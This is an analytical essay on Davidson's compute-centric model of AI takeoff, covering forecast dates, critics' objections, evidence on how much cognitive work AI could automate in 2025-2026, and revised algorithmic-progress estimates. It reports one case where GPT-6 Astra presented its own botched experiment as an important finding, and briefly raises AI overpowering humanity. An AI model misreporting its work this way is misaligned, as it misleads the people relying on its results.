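His median hardly differs from the model's because the two adjustments nearly cancel at that point, but his distribution is wider. A 30 percent increase accounts for his 80th percentile but would raise the 90th only to about 16 years, so his estimate of 20 years includes some further allowance for a very slow takeoff.

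These probabilities assume that developers test and release AI in the usual way, without an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months out of concern about catastrophe. Davidson described his views as "massively in flux".

The best evidence he sees for a slower takeoff comes from games. AI took decades to get from beginner level to beating the best players at chess, Go and checkers, so it would be surprising if AI crossed the human range in most paid work in under ten years. He replies that AI crossed the range of paid professionals much faster. Investment in game-playing programs also grew more slowly, and the programs did not help improve themselves. These differences weaken the comparison, but he still considers it a very important subject for further research.

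The period that matters for safety could be shorter than takeoff as he defines it, because clear warnings of danger might appear only after AI can automate 20 percent of tasks, and AI might be able to overpower humanity before it can automate 100 percent. He also thinks a takeoff lasting decades is hard to defend unless AGI is extremely difficult to develop. AI systems worth tens of trillions of dollars a year would attract so much investment, and do so much research, that training runs would probably reach AGI within about ten years.

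### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson's best guess is that less than a year would pass between AGI and superintelligence, which he defines as AI that very significantly surpasses people at about 100 percent of cognitive tasks. The estimate assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and it applies to AGI that does not rely on extra runtime compute to make up for a smaller training run.

The argument is mainly about software, where human researchers were already doubling the efficiency of algorithms about once a year. By the time developers train AGI, they could run enough copies of it to increase the cognitive labour in software research more than tenfold. The copies would need no sleep and might think much faster than people. Davidson infers that the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI would take a month or less.

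If efficiency kept doubling every month, a year would bring 12 doublings, or 3.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), nearly as much as the best-guess gap between 20 percent and full automation. But with a parallelisation exponent of 0.7, ten times the labour speeds up research only fivefold. Each doubling would then take 2.4 months, and a year would bring 1.5 OOMs. Davidson expects labour to increase more than tenfold, so the speed-up could be larger.

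His starting figure of one doubling a year is also more optimistic than the one doubling every two and a half years he assumed for the model.

Chips would be improving quickly too, since AI would already have spent years helping to design and make them. Davidson concedes that further progress in chips and software may be much harder by then. The need for experiments or long training runs could also slow progress, as could a shortage of chips if AGI needs little training compute.

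He expects superintelligence within a year even with these obstacles. The simulation supports only part of this claim, because its list of tasks includes only those that people can do. It can estimate how fast effective compute would grow after AGI, but not how much more would be needed to far surpass people at everything.

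## Why a wider gap can bring full automation earlier

If the compute needed for full automation stays the same, widening the gap between 20 and 100 percent makes takeoff in the Full Takeoff Model longer but also makes it end earlier. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, Schneider-Joseph called this counterintuitive and advised Davidson to point it out wherever readers might come across it. It also makes the input labels confusing, because a narrow gap counts as "aggressive" for shortening takeoff even though, as Davidson notes, it delays AGI.

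A wider gap can bring full automation earlier because the model measures the gap downwards from AGI. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, widening the gap lowers the threshold for 20 percent automation without changing the AGI requirement. Useful AI then starts attracting investment and helping with research sooner, so more of the progress towards AGI happens at the faster pace.

### Gaps of 2 and 6 orders of magnitude

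In Davidson's first worked example of the three-factor equation, effective compute grows by 110 percent a year, or 0.48 OOMs, without AI's help. Suppose this speed holds until AI can do 20 percent of tasks, and AI's help then multiplies it by 2.5, the average speed-up in Davidson's simulations, to 1.2 OOMs a year. The largest training run of early 2022 was 11.5 OOMs short of 10^36, so:

years to full automation = (11.5 − gap) ÷ 0.48 + gap ÷ 1.2

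| | Gap of 2 OOMs | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 20 percent | 10^34 FLOP | 10^32 FLOP | 10^30 FLOP |
| Years from early 2022 to 20 percent | 19.8 | 15.6 | 11.5 |
| Years of takeoff | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Years from early 2022 to full automation | 21.5 | 19.0 | 16.5 |

With the widest gap, takeoff lasts three times as long as with the narrowest, but full automation comes five years earlier. Without help from AI, full automation would take 24 years whatever the gap.

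Each OOM added to the gap takes 0.83 years to cross instead of 2.08, so it lengthens takeoff by 0.83 years and brings AGI forward by 1.25. Conversely, shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by three. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* reports the same ratio from experiments with the full model. In the simple version, the ratio of AGI delay to takeoff reduction always equals the speed-up minus one, here 1.5. The exact match is partly luck, because the full model also includes AI's help before it reaches 20 percent and faster investment growth after wake-up.

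A wider gap also makes wake-up happen earlier, although the formula for the lower part of the curve exaggerates this effect. Davidson's evidence from the AI of 2022 puts the gap below about 9 orders of magnitude.

### What the comparison holds fixed

A wider gap delays full automation if the 20 percent threshold stays fixed and the AGI requirement moves instead. With the 20 percent threshold at 10^32 FLOP, a gap of 2 OOMs puts the AGI requirement at 10^34 FLOP, and a gap of 6 OOMs puts it at 10^38. The same calculation gives full automation after 17.3 years with the narrow gap and 20.6 years with the wide one.

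A forecaster who widens the gap therefore has to know which threshold moved, because takeoff lengthens either way but the effect on AGI's arrival differs. AGI comes sooner if the lower threshold falls because AI turns out to need less compute than expected for routine office work, and later if the upper threshold rises because the hardest research tasks turn out to need longer training.

Forecasters are usually unsure of both thresholds, and Davidson expects a high AGI requirement to come with a wide gap. Using the midpoints of his ranges, a requirement of 10^30 FLOP comes with a gap of 2.5 OOMs, and a requirement of 10^38 FLOP with a gap of 5.5 OOMs. In the simple calculation, moving from the lower requirement to the higher one lengthens takeoff from 2.1 years to 4.6 and delays full automation by 13 years. A slow takeoff is then a sign of late AGI, even though widening the gap alone would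 bring AGI forward.

In a footnote on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra also says she expects slower takeoff to go with a later start. She defines takeoff differently, by how fast physical technology advances once AI can do scientists' intellectual work.

Schneider-Joseph asked Davidson to report how strongly each input correlates with the AGI date across all the Monte Carlo runs, in which the other inputs vary too. This would show whether wide gaps tend to occur with early or late AGI in the model, though the result would depend partly on the correlations Davidson had entered between the inputs.

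### Slower takeoff and earlier AGI

Davidson presents the result as a general lesson that should hold even for readers who reject the compute-centric framework: for a given difficulty of AGI, slower takeoff means earlier AGI. His argument has four steps:

1. If takeoff is slower, AGI is much harder to develop than AI that significantly speeds up AI progress.
2. Since the difficulty of AGI is fixed, the AI that speeds up progress must be easier to develop, so it arrives earlier.
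3. Once it exists, progress accelerates.
4. AGI therefore arrives earlier too.

Step 1 is the weak step, because takeoff can also be slow when AI gives less help. If the speed-up in the 4-OOM case is 1.5 instead of 2.5 and the difficulty of AGI stays the same, takeoff lasts 5.6 years instead of 3.3, and AGI arrives 2.2 years later. So even within the model, the lesson holds for wider gaps but not for slower takeoffs in general.

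The critic who examined the model's code also objects that users can change the gap while holding every other input fixed, when in reality one cause may affect several inputs. For example, if organisations find AI hard to integrate, takeoff may be slow and AI may also contribute less to research.

To illustrate this, the critic kept the AGI requirement at 10^36 FLOP and changed three other inputs:

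- The gap widens from 4 to 7 OOMs.
- The tasks AI cannot yet do hold research back more, with ρ at −1.25 instead of −0.5. Automating half of research tasks can then multiply research by at most 3.5, instead of 8.
- Developers can no longer use extra runtime compute in place of training compute. The critic's reasoning is that costly integration may leave demand only for models that are cheap to run.

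With these changes, takeoff is slower and AGI arrives later than in Davidson's best-guess run.

The example shows that the model's inputs can combine this way, but the scenario it describes is not very plausible. With the AGI requirement fixed, a gap of 7 OOMs means that the first fifth of tasks takes 1,000 times less training compute to automate than in the best-guess run, and integration problems would hardly have that effect. Removing the runtime trade probably also accounts for much of the delay, since Davidson estimated that the trade alone brings full automation forward by about five years. AI companies can use expensive models in their own research even if their customers won't pay for them.

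The objection doesn't depend on these choices. In the simple calculation, full automation takes 15.2 years with a gap of 7 OOMs if AI's speed-up stays at 2.5. If the speed-up falls below about 1.5, full automation takes longer than the 19 years it takes with a gap of 4 OOMs. To delay full automation, whatever widens the gap would therefore also have to remove about two thirds of the extra speed AI provides.

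Integration costs are unlikely to do this by themselves, because slow adoption in hospitals or law firms could leave AI research nearly unaffected. Scarce data is a more serious problem. Without good training data for projects that last months, AI will struggle with long projects in research as well as elsewhere. The same shortage would then slow takeoff and weaken the feedback. The three correlations Davidson considers most important in his Monte Carlo analysis do not include a link of this kind.

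### Takeoffs of more than ten years

Davidson's other lesson is that takeoff will not last much more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. In his report, Davidson argues that these three claims are hard to hold together:

- AI short of AGI will have huge effects, such as generating tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars a year.
- The training requirement for AGI is not extremely large.
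- Decades will pass between AI with those huge effects and AGI.

Huge effects would bring in enough investment and automated research for developers to reach a moderate training requirement within about ten years, not decades.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. At fivefold a year, it grows by 7 OOMs in ten years, so a longer takeoff needs a gap of more than 7 OOMs. This gap is in addition to the distance to 20 percent automation, which he also thought was large. If 20 percent automation takes 10^28 FLOP, a takeoff of more than ten years puts AGI above 10^35 FLOP. If it takes 10^32, Davidson's best guess, AGI must be above 10^39. By experimenting with the model, he found a limit of about 10^38, which lies between these figures.

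The critic suspects this reasoning is circular. If the claim that progress will be fast comes from the model, it can't be evidence that the model is right. If it comes from somewhere else, Davidson should say where.

The criticism is only partly fair, because Davidson cites measured trends. OpenAI estimated that the efficiency of algorithms for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, doubled every 16 months, and Epoch estimated every 10 months. FLOP per dollar doubled every two and a half years. Without any growth in spending, these trends together add 0.35 to 0.48 OOMs a year, or 3.5 to 4.8 OOMs in ten years, about the size of his best-guess gap. If algorithms for AGI improve as slowly as the model assumes, the ten-year total is only 2.4 OOMs. The measurements also come from years when research investment was growing, so they don't show what would happen if investors lost interest.

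The critic describes one such case, in which AI automates a set of easy tasks, a shortage of good data prevents it from learning the rest, and disappointed investors pull back. Takeoff could then be long even though AGI needs only a moderate amount of compute.

Suppose AGI needs 10^32 FLOP and the gap is 4 OOMs. If spending stops growing and AI doesn't help with research, only software and hardware improve, each by 40 percent a year. Under the three-factor equation, effective compute then grows by 0.35 OOMs a year, so takeoff lasts 11.5 years even though the requirement is a million times below 10^38. If AI made software and hardware improve 2.5 times as fast, takeoff would last only 4.6 years, even with flat spending. An investment slump therefore produces a long takeoff only if AI also does little to speed up research, or if the shortage of data directly slows progress.

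An example that Davidson uses to argue for a wide gap also weakens this lesson. He suggests that people may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, mostly in agriculture, with methods that came nowhere near automating all of them. Those methods created enormous value and attracted heavy investment, yet centuries later many of the remaining tasks still needed people. Huge effects lead quickly to AGI only if the investment they attract also helps automate the harder tasks. In Davidson's framework it always does, because every task is on one scale of effective compute.

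Davidson does not treat the lesson as a strict rule. He gives takeoff about a 20 percent chance of lasting more than ten years and lists reasons progress could slow after 20 percent automation. Hardware may approach its physical limits, new researchers may need years of training, and people may deliberately slow down because of the risks. He also told the critic that many readers have never thought through such futures in detail, which suggests the model could still change their minds. The critic replied that these readers are the most likely to adopt the model's assumptions without noticing them.

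Similar reasoning led Davidson to raise his probability of AGI by 2060. Avoiding AGI by then, he argues, would require that nobody before 2040 develops AI good enough for investment and automated research to lead to AGI within a couple of decades. Such AI may be much easier to build than AGI itself. He used to worry more that the last 10 percent of tasks would delay AGI. He now expects AI that can do 90 percent of cognitive tasks to attract so much money, and speed up research so much, that automation of the rest would follow fairly soon. In his report, he concludes that avoiding AGI by 2060 probably requires both a very high training requirement and a narrow gap, although poor returns to research could also delay AGI past that date.

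The critic's scenario could also avoid AGI by 2060, but only with a much deeper slump than the one in the example. With a requirement of 10^32 FLOP and a gap of 4 OOMs, the simple calculation puts 20 percent automation in 2029. Full automation would be delayed until 2060 only if effective compute grew by less than 30 percent a year for three decades, compared with 110 percent before takeoff.

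## Whether AI had reached 20 percent automation by 2025

AI probably could not have automated 20 percent of cognitive tasks at the end of 2025, even if every organisation had wanted it to. An estimate of 2 to 10 percent fits the evidence better. The range is wide mainly because people disagree about how to count work that AI does but a person still has to check.

### The conditions AI has to meet

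Under Davidson's definitions, a task counts if an organisation could profitably hand it to AI after at most a year of changes, and if there is enough computing power to replace everyone doing it. AI has reached 20 percent when such tasks account for a fifth of what people earned from cognitive work in 2020, even if nobody has lost a job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives the example of preparing a podcast. If AI wrote the questions, that task would count even though the host would still have to ask good follow-ups during the recording. Because the test allows a year for reorganisation, what firms did in 2026 with the models of late 2025 is also evidence about 2025.

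To automate 20 percent of cognitive work, AI has to take over part of the work in a great many occupations. Programming is probably the kind of paid work AI does best, but AI that did everything software engineers do would still be only about an eighth of the way to 20 percent. Epoch AI puts the number of software engineering jobs in the United States at about 1.7 million, with median pay of $133,000, which comes to roughly $226 billion a year. That is 2.4 percent of the American labour market, which *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) values at $9.4 trillion.

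### What revenue shows

Twenty percent of cognitive tasks is worth about $10 trillion a year by Davidson's conversion, or about $500 billion for each 1 percent. OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion equals the value of 0.03 percent of tasks.

AI revenue grew very quickly in 2026. In July, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) put the industry's revenue at over $50 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of tasks. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach an annual rate of more than $200 billion by December, or 0.4 percent. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 shows third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. Even $200 billion a year is one-fiftieth of the $10 trillion that corresponds to 20 percent automation.

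Low AI revenue doesn't rule out 20 percent automation, because AI companies charge far less than the people whose work their models do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with experts on professional tasks that took the experts nearly seven hours on average. An expert's time cost $361 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-5 produced its version for 1/474 of that cost, or about 76 cents. If AI did a fifth of the world's cognitive work at that ratio, developers would collect only about $21 billion a year.

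Revenue also reflects what customers use now, which may be much less than they could use after a year of reorganisation. It overstates automation when customers use AI for homework or amusement, which replaces nobody's paid work, or when scarce chips raise prices. Wiblin notes that the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026.

Correcting for price is possible, but the result depends almost entirely on a guess about what share of the pay for the work AI replaces goes to developers. If they collect a tenth, revenue of $50 billion implies 1 percent automation and $200 billion implies 4 percent. If they collect a hundredth, the same revenues imply 10 and 40 percent.

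The low price of each task also suggests that computing power was not the main obstacle, at least for short tasks that end in a document. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon run on cheap models. But less computing power was available in 2025, since the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The best models are also much more expensive to run. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think many tasks are not valuable enough to justify paying for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

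### Exposure and use

Exposure studies estimate how much of people's work AI is technically able to do. Chopra and colleagues catalogued more than 32,000 skills among 151 million American workers in 923 occupations. They matched these skills with over 13,000 AI tools and weighted the matches by wages. They concluded that AI could perform skills worth 11.7 percent of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year. Visible adoption was concentrated in computing and technology, which accounted for 2.2 percent of wages.

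The 11.7 percent figure is generous because Chopra and colleagues count a skill if AI has demonstrated it in at least one setting, whether or not AI is reliable or a firm would profit from using it. But they divide by all wages, including pay for physical labour. If a third of pay were for physical labour, the same skills would be worth about 17.5 percent of cognitive pay, so even this generous measure of exposure would be slightly below 20 percent.

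Usage data cover only what people have already given AI to do. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved. Epoch AI cites it and a study of ChatGPT as evidence that use varies greatly between occupations. But a count of conversations doesn't show how much of a task AI took over. Asking AI about one clause of a contract and having it draft the whole contract both count as legal work. Rapid growth in use, such as the doubling of near-daily use that Stewart reports, is therefore hard to convert into a share of tasks automated.

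### Short professional tasks

GDPval is the best evidence for a high figure because it covers many well-paid occupations and compares AI directly with people. Patwardhan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, chose 44 mainly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts compared AI's results with people's without being told which were which.

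Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, reached parity with the experts.

Parity does not mean that AI can replace half the work, because someone has to find out which half is good. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated the cost of trying AI once, checking the result and redoing the task if it isn't good enough:

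cost = AI's cost + checking + (share rejected × expert's cost)

Checking took an expert 109 minutes on average and cost $86. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent, so the cost per task was 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 = $307, which is 15 percent less than the $361 it cost without AI.

The result depends heavily on what the firm will accept. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29 percent of its answers on those tasks as bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest were usable but weaker than the expert's. A firm that accepted everything usable would therefore keep about 82 percent of all GPT-5's work.

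The table extends the calculation to other standards. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about 32 percent of American pay, so the last column multiplies the saving by 0.32. This assumes that all the work in these occupations resembles the benchmark.

| What the firm accepts | Share accepted | Cost per task | Saving | Share of US pay saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's work when it wins the comparison | 39 percent | $307 | 15 percent | 5 percent |
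| The same standard, with a model that wins half the time | 50 percent | $267 | 26 percent | 8 percent |
| Any usable work from GPT-5 | 82 percent | $151 | 58 percent | 19 percent |
| Everything, after checking | 100 percent | $87 | 76 percent | 24 percent |

Much of the work in these occupations is unlike the tasks in GDPval, which leaves out those that need private company software, conversations with other people or unwritten knowledge. GDPval also gives the AI complete instructions. When the researchers shortened the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. If half of the work in these occupations is like GDPval, the range of 5 to 19 percent for GPT-5 falls to about 2.5 to 9 percent. Similar tasks in other occupations would raise that range by some amount.

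The calculation may overstate the cost of checking AI's work, since managers also check what people write and GDPval leaves that cost out. But firms could hardly stop checking AI's work. Experts rated about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. These catastrophic failures made up nearly 2 percent of all its answers. The estimated savings don't include the damage such mistakes would do.

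Repeated attempts help less than they would if every attempt had the same chance of success. Under that assumption, retrying GPT-5 until it succeeded would save 39 percent instead of 15. But Wiblin reports a rule of thumb at METR that when a model succeeds half the time overall on a set of tasks, it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest.

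### Whole projects

AI did much worse in 2025 when it had to deliver a finished project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In mid-2026 the top score was still 4.17 percent, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* (2026). One researcher interviewed for the article described a window design that looks attractive but has the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for.

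These scores understate automation in Davidson's sense. An agent that does nine tenths of a project correctly gets no credit, although a firm might profit from having a person finish it. The projects are also mostly multimedia work that takes people several days, so they are a poor sample of paid work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* adds that the first tests probably did not elicit the models' best performance.

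A researcher at Epoch AI tried a less formal test, published in February 2026, by giving the AI agents of the time three pieces of his own work:

- Claude Code had to rebuild the website for *GATE*, Epoch's economic model of AI. The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article from survey data. After two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments in all, he still thought it would be easier to start again.
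- ChatGPT Atlas, an AI that operates a web browser, had to move an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. It copied the main text but invented the footnotes.

None of the results was good enough to use. He had chosen tasks that should be hard for AI, and three tasks from one person's job are weak evidence about the economy. Still, copying an article is tedious work that needs no special expertise. AI's failure at it shows how AI could produce professional-quality documents while automating very little of the work around them.

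### Jobs and productivity

Employment data show some effects of AI, but they don't measure the share of tasks it has automated. Chopra and colleagues cite payroll records in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 13 percent, relative to other workers, in occupations exposed to AI. We would expect such a fall if AI were taking over work that firms used to give beginners, but firms may also have hired fewer beginners for other reasons, or because they expected AI to improve. Young workers also earn a small part of total pay, so even a large fall in their employment would account for little of the 20 percent.

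Productivity data can rule out that firms were already using AI for 20 percent of cognitive work. With the capital stock fixed and Davidson's values for weak links, automating that share of cognitive tasks would raise output by at least 11 or 12 percent, and no gain close to that size has occurred. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

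The same data can't distinguish between no automation and a little. If AI did 1 percent of cognitive work, output would rise by at least about half a percent, which is easy to miss among normal economic fluctuations. The data also don't measure what AI could do if firms reorganised.

### Why people disagree about 20 percent

There is a reasonable case from GDPval that AI had reached 20 percent automation by the end of 2025. The best models matched experts across dozens of occupations, most of GPT-5's work was usable, and firms had barely begun to reorganise. Drafting and checking are separate tasks in Davidson's framework, so AI can automate drafting even if people do all the checking.

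Checking AI's work often requires the same expertise as doing the work, and it uses up part of the time that AI saves. Davidson's definition requires the change to be profitable, so the savings should be measured after paying for checks and corrections. For the same model on the same GDPval tasks, these savings were 15 percent of the expert's cost if the firm insisted on work better than the expert's, and 58 percent if it accepted anything usable. A law firm and a company writing routine product descriptions might reasonably choose different standards.

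Comparisons in programming have a similar problem. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person who is new to the code. Wiblin points out that an employee who knew the code well might finish some of them in a tenth of the time. AI that can do a day's work by METR's measure may therefore save such an employee only an hour or so.

An estimate of 20 percent for 2025 requires three generous assumptions: that firms would accept work that was usable but worse than an expert's, that nearly all work in the 44 occupations resembled a self-contained GDPval task, and that AI could also do a fair amount of the work in other occupations. If firms accepted usable work but only half of the work in the 44 occupations was suitable, the estimate would be about 9 percent. Adding some similar work from other occupations makes 10 percent a reasonable upper end.

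The lower estimate assumes that AI could have taken over half of what software engineers do, and that half accounts for 1.2 percent of American pay. Small parts of other office jobs, such as routine writing and data analysis, bring the total to about 2 percent.

The range of 2 to 10 percent corresponds to $1 trillion to $5 trillion of work a year, and firms were using AI for only a small part of that work. A figure near 5 percent seems most likely. Most of the evidence is American, and the worldwide share may be lower because AI saves less money where wages are low.

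### What changed in 2026

Programming changed first, and Wiblin traces the change to Claude Opus 4.5, which programmers began trusting with substantial projects in December 2025. By July 2026 the best models often completed programming tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. Most of these tasks are well specified and have results that a computer can check, so this progress raises the estimate of automation far more for software engineering than for the rest of the economy.

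AI also became better at operating ordinary software, which had been a serious weakness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

AI improved most at completing whole projects. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, where the top score had been 4.17 percent only months earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent. Better testing may explain part of the rise, but a tenfold increase on paid projects is strong evidence that AI could do much more work than in 2025.

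A score of 41 percent on a benchmark of freelance projects does not mean that AI could automate 41 percent of cognitive tasks. Freelance projects come with a clear brief and end with a file the client can inspect, while much other work consists of deciding what to do and dealing with colleagues. Epoch AI expects high scores on such benchmarks to mean that people delegate more work to AI, as programmers already do, not that whole professions disappear.

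Newer models still needed supervision when Epoch AI later tested them on its own work. In October 2026, its researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the best two models met 65 percent of the standards for human employees. The work on every task would still have needed revision.

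A score of 65 percent does not mean 65 percent automation, as one error shows. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too little space to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A person using this work would have had to catch the mistake and redo much of the analysis, or would have published a false result.

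In November, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Hong (2026) concluded in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. The test is also biased against finding automation, because the researchers had removed a basic chart-making task that AI could usually do on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

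Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argued that Anthropic's newest models were "almost" AGI, which he defined as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. His claim is compatible with less than 20 percent automation because Davidson's measure includes the thinking in all jobs. Mollick's definition, as he acknowledges, leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

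The GDPval calculation suggests that better models alone could raise the figure to about 12 percent of American pay. This assumes that half of the work in the 44 occupations is suitable for AI and that firms save 76 percent on each task, which they would if all AI work passed its check but checking still cost as much as in 2025. AI could exceed 12 percent by doing work that needs less checking, by handling conversations and incomplete instructions, or by taking over more work in other occupations. AI made progress on all three in 2026, so a range of 5 to 20 percent is reasonable for the end of 2026, with 20 percent possible but unlikely.

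## Recalculating the dates with newer data

If AI could automate between 5 and 20 percent of cognitive tasks at the end of 2026, progress was roughly ten years ahead of Davidson's model, whose median date for 6 percent automation was 2036. Algorithms had improved much faster than he assumed. Later forecasters also concluded from AI's performance that full automation needs far less compute than 10^36 FLOP.

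### Which inputs were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compared Cotra's and Davidson's growth rates with measurements by Epoch AI. He relied on John Crox, who had published an update of Davidson's model in 2025. The figures below are yearly multiples, so 1.3 means growth of 30 percent a year.

| Input | Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest training runs | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
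| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The figure of 2.8 follows from the other two in its column. Alexander found that the forecasts of spending and chip prices were roughly correct. Physical compute still grew faster than expected because developers also made their training runs longer, which neither model included. But algorithms account for about three quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale. Effective compute takes 21 years to grow from the largest training run of early 2022 to 10^36 FLOP if it grows 3.6-fold a year, and 11 years if it grows 10.7-fold.

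Cotra said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. Her chief source was Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of image recognition. They retrained six models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a system that does not yet exist.

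Cotra's caution explains only part of the error, since even if the compute required halves every 16 months, efficiency grows by only 68 percent a year. Alexander attributes the rest to the choice of task, because matching AlexNet had become easy and efficiency improves much faster on problems at the limit of what AI can do. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra for entering such rates as single numbers instead of distributions. In her results, dates as early as the median forecast of 2026 had less than a 10 percent chance.

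### How fast algorithms improve

Even threefold a year may be too low. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, C, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b rises as algorithms improve. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share the same algorithms and data. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

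e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. The uncertainty range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked instead at the models with the most efficient algorithms, regardless of how capable they were, the factor was about 9.

Some of this progress may depend on training runs continuing to grow. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. He thinks this dependence on scale barely affects AI companies' own estimates, which they probably update every few months. It could matter more for comparisons across several years, and Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for it.

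Progress has also accelerated. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, although their method also detected acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. This looks more like one improvement reaching two companies at different times than a rate of progress that keeps doubling.

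In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) use OpenAI's figures for pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. They calculate that the models' error in predicting a fixed sample of OpenAI's code has fallen seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The trend alone does not show how much of the speedup came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

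Anthropic's chief science officer attributes most AI progress to algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, commenting there, points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only most models. Still, if the largest training run had grown 3.6-fold a year from early 2022, it would have reached nearly 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026, so these models achieved a great deal with relatively little compute.

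### The 2025 update

Crox kept the structure of Davidson's model and replaced two of its inputs.

Crox first updated the growth rate using Epoch AI's data. He assumed that physical compute grows four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Together, these make effective compute grow about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. That model has no direct setting for software progress, so he kept the software return at 1.25 and made research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, which gives the threefold efficiency gain (2.4^1.25 is about 3). He also made the largest training run's share of the world's computing grow faster. He did not change the growth of worldwide chip spending because he thought the AI boom had not yet increased chip production much.

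He then estimated the training requirement from what AI could already do, instead of from comparisons with the brain:

1. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Progress in algorithms since 2022 raises this to about 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP. Crox put OpenAI's o1 at about 10^27, using its price as a guide to its size.
2. He judged that late-2024 systems could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, with 1 to 10 percent plausible. He cited a METR test in which the best models matched researchers who had about four hours for each problem.
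3. He took Davidson's estimates to be 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) from 1 to 20 percent automation and 4 more from 20 to 100 percent.
4. If every doubling of the share between 1 and 20 percent takes equal compute, 2.5 percent lies 0.6 OOMs above 1 percent. That leaves 5.4 OOMs to full automation.
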